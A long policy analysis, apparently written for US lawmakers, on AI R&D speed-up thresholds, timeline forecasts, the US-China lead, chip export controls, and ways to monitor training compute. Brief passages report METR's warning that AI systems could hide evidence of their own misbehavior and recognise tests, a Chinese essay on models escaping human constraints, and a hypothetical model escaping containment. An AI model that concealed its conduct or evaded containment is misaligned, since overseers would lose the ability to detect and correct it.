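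In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the confidential version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the figure roughly two.

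The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

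As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

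Cotra, by contrast, thinks METR's findings show that progress has already doubled. Counting expected progress makes sense in a warning system, since a company that waits for proof gets less warning. But this threshold measures the speed of progress, so crossing it doesn't show that any model is dangerous. Companies also list risks generously in securities filings, to protect themselves if investors later sue.

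A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would adjust the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts seem to disagree by more than 20 years, partly because they are about different things. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives one of the latest dates. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives much earlier dates in his November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The researcher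 Ege Erdil gave his estimates later that month in a debate on Patel's podcast. Anthropic's forecast dates from March 2025, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines it skeptically.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
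| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About a 20 percent chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
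| Anthropic | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

The institute's dates are less certain than they sound. The superforecasters gave the milestone an 80 percent chance of happening this century, so a median of 2047 implies only about a 40 percent chance by then. But AI could take over most AI research, or help someone make a biological weapon, without reaching the milestone, because it could still fall short of the best lawyers or architects. Patel's prediction about AI researchers is therefore consistent with the panel's forecast, but his prediction about every field is not.

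Erdil is often more cautious than people like Patel, but his estimates would still justify considerable concern. He expects full automation around 2040, yet he sees a one-in-five chance of a drastic change in little more than two years. Few governments would ignore a danger with those odds, so the chance of an early date matters more for policy than the median.

Experts seem to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, while Anthropic may have overestimated how soon AI will match Nobel laureates in most disciplines. In 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a $1 million prize. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's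 AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests that the experts expected slower progress in mathematics, though one early success doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast. Patel cited the advances in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind. Anthropic's forecast has only a few months to run, and METR's finding that AI can't yet do the most important parts of training on its own doesn't suggest that AI has reached the level Anthropic predicted.

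Forecasters also change their predicted dates often. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. A law that depended on AI reaching a certain level in a particular year would soon be out of date.

### What would change people's minds

Supporters of a pause would have a weaker case if the acceleration faded as the easy discoveries ran out. They would also have to reconsider if independent testers spent a year trying to make highly capable agents break their instructions and failed. Opponents of new mandates would struggle to defend their position if a model did great damage after escaping from an environment that outside security experts had approved, since nobody could then blame careless containment. Evaluators might also persuade some opponents by publishing evidence of the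 same acceleration in messy real-world work at several companies.

A year without incidents would be harder to interpret, because it might mean either that companies had fixed the problem or that models had become better at hiding what they do. METR warned in October that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior. Because of that possibility, and because models can recognize tests, good news is less convincing than bad news. But people who are worried can use the same reasoning to explain away almost any reassuring result, so they should be able to say what result would satisfy them.

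### Acting before there is proof

Congress may have to decide before anyone has this evidence. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, disagreed about how likely rapid, automated AI progress was. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, still treats such progress as a potential source of major strategic surprise.

The main argument for acting early is that laws take time to work. The first licensed audits under the FRONTIER Act might begin a year and a half after Congress passed it. If AI advanced at twice its earlier pace, it would make three years' worth of progress in that time. If conclusive evidence appeared only a year before a disaster, a law passed in response would come too late. Unlike mass deaths, an unnecessary law would also be reversible, since Congress could repeal it.

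This argument, however, could also have justified stopping a great deal of useful research, because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any powerful technology. Acting early also does harm, some of which can't be reversed. If a rule delays a new treatment, repealing the rule doesn't help the patients who died waiting. Officials may keep powers they no longer need, and voters who accepted a costly halt for a danger that never appeared may ignore the next warning.

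The amount of evidence Congress needs should depend on what it plans to do. A halt would be very disruptive from the first day, so it needs a strong case that the danger is both near and large. Amodei's waiting period needs a weaker case. Incident reporting and access for evaluators would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small, because they impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let members read in confidence what the company removed from METR's assessment, without delaying any models.

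## Would a US slowdown hand the lead to China?

A subpoena would not reduce American developers' lead over China, but a pause or a long waiting period could shrink or eliminate it if Chinese developers kept working. The same dangerous abilities could then come from companies that American regulators, courts and journalists can't examine. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said of the AI race, "Sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

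People who worry mainly about Chinese military power want the lead for its own sake. Those who worry about losing control of AI have less reason to care who builds a dangerous model, since one that escapes from a lab in California could do as much damage as one from China. But they also value a lead, because a developer that is well ahead can pause to check a model and still be ahead when it resumes. For them, the objection that a slowdown would help China is mostly about how long the United States can pause without losing its lead.

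Some of the risk from advanced AI already comes from China, regardless of what Congress does, according to a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of the report. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, scored 38.6 percent on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. Its developer published the weights, so no American agency could have withdrawn it.

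### How far ahead the United States is

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The research group Epoch AI estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CNAS gave a range of three to 12 months.

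These figures generally measure the time since the best US models first reached the same scores, so they depend heavily on which tests are used. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Developers can choose tests that suit their models, which is a good reason to give more weight to CAISI's results. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China.

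In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That is compatible with a gap of several months. If one model scores 97 percent on a test and another scores 94, the scores differ by about 3 percent, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes, and fixing them could take a long time.

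Sources also disagree about whether the gap between the US and China is narrowing or widening. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that China might lag by up to nine months and described pressures on Chinese labs including export controls and a crackdown on copying. CFR thinks the gap may be widening because US companies are using AI to develop their next models faster.

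If that is right, a lag measured in months understates how far behind China is. Suppose a Chinese model matches the best US model of eight months ago, and US developers have since progressed twice as fast as Chinese ones. At their current speed, the Chinese developers would need 16 months to reach today's US level.

CAISI compared only publicly available models, but the leading US companies use stronger ones internally for months before release, so their real lead may be longer than the published one. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, and outsiders know even less about those.

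### What a wait would cost

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its developers stop for three months. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, the lead falls to three months. If something has halved their speed, they make only a month and a half of progress, and the lead falls to four and a half months. The table shows the same calculation for longer pauses.

| Length of the US wait | US position if China moves at full speed | US position if China moves at half speed |
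|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months behind | Level |
| 24 months | 18 months behind | 6 months behind |

A single short wait is affordable on most estimates of the gap. A two-year pause isn't, unless China nearly stops as well.

The waiting period that Amodei proposes would apply to each significantly more capable model, so the delays could add up. With six-month generations and a 90-day wait, US companies would make six months of progress every nine months. A rival moving at the normal American speed would erase a six-month lead in two generations. But if China moved at two thirds of the normal American speed, the lead would hold steady, and at half the normal speed it would grow by a month and a half per generation. Supporters of pacing could therefore accept slower US progress indefinitely if they could keep China's progress even slower.

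The actual loss would probably be smaller. Lifland's median estimate is that fully automated AI research would be delayed by about two months, which is less than the shortest estimates of the gap between the US and China.

China's progress may also depend on America's. Chinese developers learn from US research and copy US models, so they would have less to learn from if American companies released less. That would reduce how much of its lead the US lost in a slowdown, but it wouldn't do much to slow a Chinese company that was finding new methods on its own.

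### Protecting the lead

Amodei wants to combine pacing with limits on chip exports, a crackdown on copying and a rapid increase in lab security. He wrote that these measures could "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies," according to Newsweek. In the illustration above, they would move China from the full-speed column to the half-speed one.

Lab security may matter most, because even a slow developer can steal a model. Someone who copied the weights of the best American model could erase a six-month lead in a day. A pause might make this worse, since a finished model is still worth stealing while it sits unused on a company's servers. The thief would still need chips to run the model and staff who could improve it, but would have skipped the most expensive part of the work.

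Copying a model through its outputs, called distillation, is slower. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Companies can respond by checking customers' identities, looking for suspicious patterns of use and hiding the model's detailed reasoning. They can't block distillation completely, because any useful answer can become training data and a copier can spread its questions across many accounts.

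Distillation can help a follower catch up but is much less useful for getting ahead, because the follower learns from a model that already exists. Followers also can't distill a model that its developer hasn't released or shared. A waiting period before release would therefore deny them new models to copy, while one that applied only to internal use would still let them distill any model on the market.

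### Chip limits in the defense bill

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips for training frontier models. In July 2026, senators put three export limits into their version of the annual defense authorization bill, but the House version didn't include them. Beijing denounced the limits as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

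The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. These include the H200, which is one generation older and which the administration still allows into China case by case. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where their chips go. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which come largely from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would press both countries to impose similar limits.

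The measures gained support in November, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive of the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. US authorities also suspect the former executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

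By December 3, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the three measures into the final defense bill, and Scott had given the last approval they needed, Faisal reported, citing Bloomberg. Politico called his support "a significant endorsement", according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Nvidia had lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure from the previous year's bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected that Trump would have to sign a defense bill with them in it because he wants the military spending.

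Even if the ban passes, it won't slow China to half speed overnight, because Chinese companies will keep the chips they already have and can rent others elsewhere. Scott said at the December hearing that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Overwatch Act includes language on this, and a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would help the Commerce Department stop such rentals. Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more computing power abroad because they feared tighter rules, which suggests they can't easily get what they need at home.

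The ban's timing makes it hard to combine with a slowdown. If Trump signed the ban this month, its 18-month minimum would end in mid-2028. Rulemaking for a slowdown law passed in 2027 could take much of that time, so the ban might expire soon after the American rules took effect. Congress would have to extend the ban or accept that US developers would slow down just as Chinese ones gained access to better chips.

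Senator Slotkin's plan, as Popli reported it, partly avoids this problem by stopping chip sales to China at the same time as AI development in the US. China could still use the chips it already has, so the plan could protect the US lead during a short pause but probably not during one lasting years.

### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang defended chip sales before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He argued that the United States is best off when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Under questioning, he added that US companies should be able to sell older generations abroad if the government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama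 Republican, called this "totally unacceptable".

Huang argues that China will buy chips elsewhere if Nvidia can't sell there. Chinese developers would then write their software for chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company that would use the income to improve them. Huawei could then compete with Nvidia in other countries, and Washington would lose its influence over China's chip supply. In May, Huang said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and that China already had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

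The claim about Huawei is plausible, since a protected market of that size would help any chipmaker. The claim that China has enough chips is harder to believe. Huang told the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which would make little sense if Chinese buyers had all they needed. He also has an obvious financial interest. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in its latest quarter, though it has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

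Much of the disagreement over export controls is about timing. Controls reduce the computing power China can use over the next two years, while American companies slow down, but over ten years they might produce a stronger Chinese chip industry and leave the United States worse off. Someone who expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come soon should therefore find the case for controls stronger than someone who expects it in the 2040s. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that export controls are important for preserving America's technological and security advantages.

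Smuggling makes chip controls less effective, but not useless. Huang said Nvidia didn't believe it had sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang also said it was hard to know who finally uses a chip after it has passed through computer makers and cloud companies. Nvidia's new tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, might help, though Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it.

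### Whether China would slow down too

The calculations above cover only slowdowns that outsiders impose on China, but its leaders might also choose to slow down if they came to share the fears of American researchers.

There are some signs that Chinese leaders take the risks of advanced AI seriously. In November 2026, the Chinese news site ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie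 Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The party closely controls its journal Qiushi, so the editors are unlikely to have published such a warning against the leadership's wishes. The essay isn't a decision to slow down, but at the least, Chinese officials can now discuss losing control of AI without sounding as if they are repeating an American worry.

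The planned law could have little effect on speed. China has required a security assessment for many public chatbots since August 2023, and Chinese developers have kept improving their models. Those rules mainly concern politically unacceptable content. A law that required companies to test for dangerous abilities during training would be a much better sign of a slowdown than one that added paperwork before release. The government also wants AI used throughout the economy, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar tools in key areas by 2027.

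China also has a reason unrelated to safety for urging caution, since a country that is behind gains if the leader stops. American officials may therefore discount Chinese warnings. Chinese officials can be equally suspicious of Americans who call for a slowdown while tightening chip controls.

China's absence from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, is weak evidence either way about whether a US slowdown would hand it the lead. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate." According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing would have required little change. The United States didn't sign either. China has joined comparable statements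 before, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognized the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI.

A more useful precedent is the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It shows that the two governments can agree on a limit when both see a danger to themselves. But neither side had to give up anything it was known to want, and a pause on frontier models would require much more of them. Democrats were pressing Trump about chip exports when he met Xi this September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

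### Three ways to pause

The Sanders and Casar bill would start a pause in the United States alone and have officials seek international agreements afterward, so China couldn't delay the pause by refusing to negotiate. Acting first might also persuade Chinese leaders that Americans take the danger seriously. But the pause would last until the new department was ready, whatever China had done by then, and a long delay could eliminate the US lead. American negotiators would also be unable to offer the pause in return for a Chinese halt, because it would already be in effect.

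Congress could instead make a pause conditional on what China does. The mildest version would begin only after the president had certified that China had adopted comparable limits, but then each country might wait for the other indefinitely. A bolder version would begin at once and end if China came within, say, three months of the frontier. This would let the United States use its lead to slow down without losing it. But the gap is hard to measure. Estimates range from three to 12 months, so officials might not know whether China had reached the threshold. A Chinese company could also hide its best model to prolong the pause, while American companies that wanted the pause to end would have an incentive to exaggerate how good Chinese models were.

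Neither country would lose ground to the other in a negotiated pause if both complied. According to Newsweek, Amodei says he would be open to a pause that was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but he thinks it unlikely. If the pause covered only the United States and China, companies might move their work to a third country. If nobody could verify it, each government would have to worry that the other was training in secret, and a cheater would gain more as AI became more powerful.

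Nuclear testing shows both what such an agreement can achieve and how it can fail. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union began a large new series of tests. In 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them fairly reliably. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. An AI agreement might likewise cover only the largest training runs at first, if inspectors could find the chips those runs require.

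Export controls could make a deal with China harder or easier. Beijing regards them as hostile, and every new restriction gives China more reason to build a chip industry that Washington can't influence. But chips are one of the few things the United States could offer in exchange for inspections, and it would have less to offer if it had already sold China all the chips China wanted.

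## Can the government monitor computing power and training?

Any limit on training, whether in a treaty or an American statute, depends on officials knowing who is training large models. They can't see software from outside a building, but the equipment needed to train a frontier model is hard to hide. Developers use tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies design. Almost all the computing power behind notable models depends on one chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The chips go into large buildings that can use as much electricity as a small city.

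Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI notes that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which is one reason governments use it to choose which models to regulate. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

### How large is a 10^26 run?

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Parameters are mostly the model's weights. Many models use only some of them for any given piece of text, and those are the active ones. Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model reads in training. Six is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per active parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how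 to adjust the parameter.

A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 4 percent below the threshold in several of the bills. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would make the model subject to the law, though it would be practically the same model.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, then 30,000 chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, they would take about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw around 40 megawatts, enough to supply more than 30,000 American homes.

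A run of that size was at or beyond the frontier when Biden's executive order used the number in 2023, but it no longer is. By 2025, xAI had about 200,000 chips at its site in Memphis, enough to finish the same run in about two weeks, and newer chips are several times faster than the H100. The Sanders and Casar bill sets a lower threshold for a pause, 10^25, which the 30,000 chips would reach in less than ten days.

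### How the bills define covered models

The bills that use 10^26 operations differ in what they count and in who can change the number.

| Bill | Threshold | What counts toward it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Over 10^26 operations | Training | Commerce secretary recommends changes to Congress |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Training | Energy secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress must approve it |
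| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Over 10^26 operations | Original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Under secretary can raise it, but only Congress can lower it |
| S. 5061 (July 2026) | Dangerous abilities, with no compute figure | Not applicable | Risk board periodically reassesses which abilities count |

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act is the most precise about later training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to particular tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Developers have been spending much more on reinforcement learning, so a law that ignored it would miss a growing share of the work. However, it isn't entirely clear from the wording whether a start-up would become a frontier developer if it downloaded a model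 that someone else had trained with more than 10^26 operations and adjusted it slightly.

Warner's U.S. Senate bill, S. 5061, avoids these problems by covering models based on what they can do. It would also have developers list each covered model in a new federal registry before release, and they could contest whether a model belonged there. Classifying models by their abilities suits a law about testing finished models, but it is much less useful for monitoring training, because officials can't identify a dangerous model this way until somebody has built it.

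### What happens to a fixed number

There is no official count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California requires a public report with each new model over that threshold, but the report doesn't have to state the amount of compute, and Stanford HAI found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold such details. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the number. Epoch AI searched for large models with undisclosed training compute by looking for benchmark scores as high as those of models known to exceed 10^25 operations. This method can mistake an efficient small model for a large one, and it can't find models that a company keeps to itself.

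By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Far fewer, including xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10^26. Epoch forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. The 10^26 threshold would then cover many models well behind the frontier. According to Stanford HAI, the computing power behind AI has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about two years.

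Better training methods cause the opposite problem. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, though the true figure could be five to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the compute, and the law wouldn't apply. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

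This has already happened with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that beat the average human score on a test of virology skills. DeepSeek built it from a model with 37 billion active parameters that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for that training, a thirtieth of the usual threshold.

Companies can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it reason for longer. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of the usual 1,000, uses about 100 times as much computing on the question. None of this computing counts toward the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act also doesn't mention the compute a large model uses to write training material for a smaller one, which the preamble to the European AI Act does include.

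Compute thresholds can still give officials some warning before a dangerous new ability spreads. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out that better methods help the largest developers too, so such an ability will probably appear first in a very large training run and only later in smaller ones. Congress could use compute to decide who has to report, and tests of ability to decide who faces stricter rules. The European law partly works this way. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, but the European Commission can add smaller ones.

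### Developer reports

The simplest way to learn about a training run is to require the developer to report it. The federal government briefly did this under Biden's order, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Companies had to report plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power.

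In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including any they planned for the next six months. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would restore some of this. Large developers would have to file a yearly statement with the under secretary before developing or operating a frontier model. But the statement would cover the company's owners, offices and contacts, not its chips or planned training runs. Officials would know which companies to contact, but might not know when a training run was coming. The 2024 rule would have been better for monitoring because it would have required companies to report planned training runs.

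Self-reporting works reasonably well with large companies, where hundreds of employees may know about a training run and a false report could become a scandal. But officials would need other sources to catch companies that don't report or that underreport.

S. 5616, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, would have required owners of large data centers to report their location and ownership. It used Biden's threshold, a theoretical peak capacity of 10^20 operations a second. An H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 for the kind of arithmetic common in training, so a site would need around 100,000 of them to qualify. A site with 30,000 would fall well short, even though it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 96 days and the bill would have covered the resulting model.

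### Checks on cloud customers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so it can easily spot a customer that rents 30,000 chips for three months.

In January 2021, at the end of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. Biden's order added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024 but hadn't completed it when Biden left office.

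S. 5616 would have written similar checks into law for cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips. These businesses would have had to record a foreign customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and where the customer would use the product, and to report transactions that might threaten national security. American customers were exempt, and the bill counted any company organized under US law as American, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware would apparently have escaped the checks.

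Cloud checks also miss companies that train in their own data centers, as Google, Meta and xAI do, and a customer can divide its work among several providers. A provider also may not know what its customer is doing. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers for software to grade, and to the provider this can look a lot like serving users.

### Tracking the chips

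The Chip Security Act is the closest Congress has come to a national system for locating AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. It is one of the three export measures that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the defense bill. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said exporters needed confidence that their chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military," in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

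The bill offers several ways to check on a chip, including inspections, statements by the company that has it, and a signal from the chip itself. The signal method works because data takes time to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a secret code that no other device has. Signals move through fiber-optic cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. That is often enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore isn't in Beijing. A late answer proves little, because an ordinary network delay could cause it.

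In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, recalled the company's representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster cosponsored the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but his account fits with the company's own products. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, could indicate which country a chip is in, though Nvidia wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling.

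Lawmakers have weakened the bill. An amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required every covered chip to permit location verification before export. The version the committee passed, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would let the commerce secretary choose inspections instead. It would also give the secretary a year to require any mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the inspections are only "periodic." An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes.

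The bill would do little to enforce a slowdown at home, because it covers only exported chips and most frontier training takes place in the United States. A domestic registry, which the United States does not have, could fill this gap. Because so few companies design and make the chips, the government could record each new chip at the factory and require large owners to report any sale, much as states do with cars. Owners would also have to declare the chips they already have, and some might not. The registry would show who owned a chip and where it was, but not what it was computing.

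### Power use and satellite images

A large AI data center needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, which are visible from space. Epoch AI uses satellite images and construction permits to estimate the capacity of some of the largest American sites. Utilities know even more, because they must plan years ahead for a customer that wants hundreds of megawatts.

This evidence is hard to fake and would be particularly helpful for monitoring countries that don't allow inspections. It works well for finding the very largest sites, but many ordinary data centers draw as much as the 40 megawatts in the example above, so a 10^26 run no longer stands out. Power use also reveals little about purpose, because a site training a new model can use electricity at much the same rate as one answering millions of users' questions.

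### Inspectors and internal use

Inspectors inside a company can learn much more. Software that manages a large cluster usually records who ran which program, on how many chips and for how long. An inspector can compare those records with what the company reported and ask employees about anything odd. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at every operating US nuclear power plant, but no federal law requires the same at AI companies. Even resident inspectors could miss work at a site they don't know about.

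They would be especially important for monitoring internal use, which no outside method can measure well. Suppose the 30,000 chips finish training the 400-billion-parameter model and the company then uses them to run it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the chips are a quarter as efficient at this as they were in training, they can run 75,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. All of those copies could be doing AI research, and the building would look much the same as it did during training.

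Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the under secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use about every three months. California's SB 53 already has a similar requirement. The licensed auditors of the biggest companies would also have to cover internal use. Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would more directly address the main worry, automated AI research.

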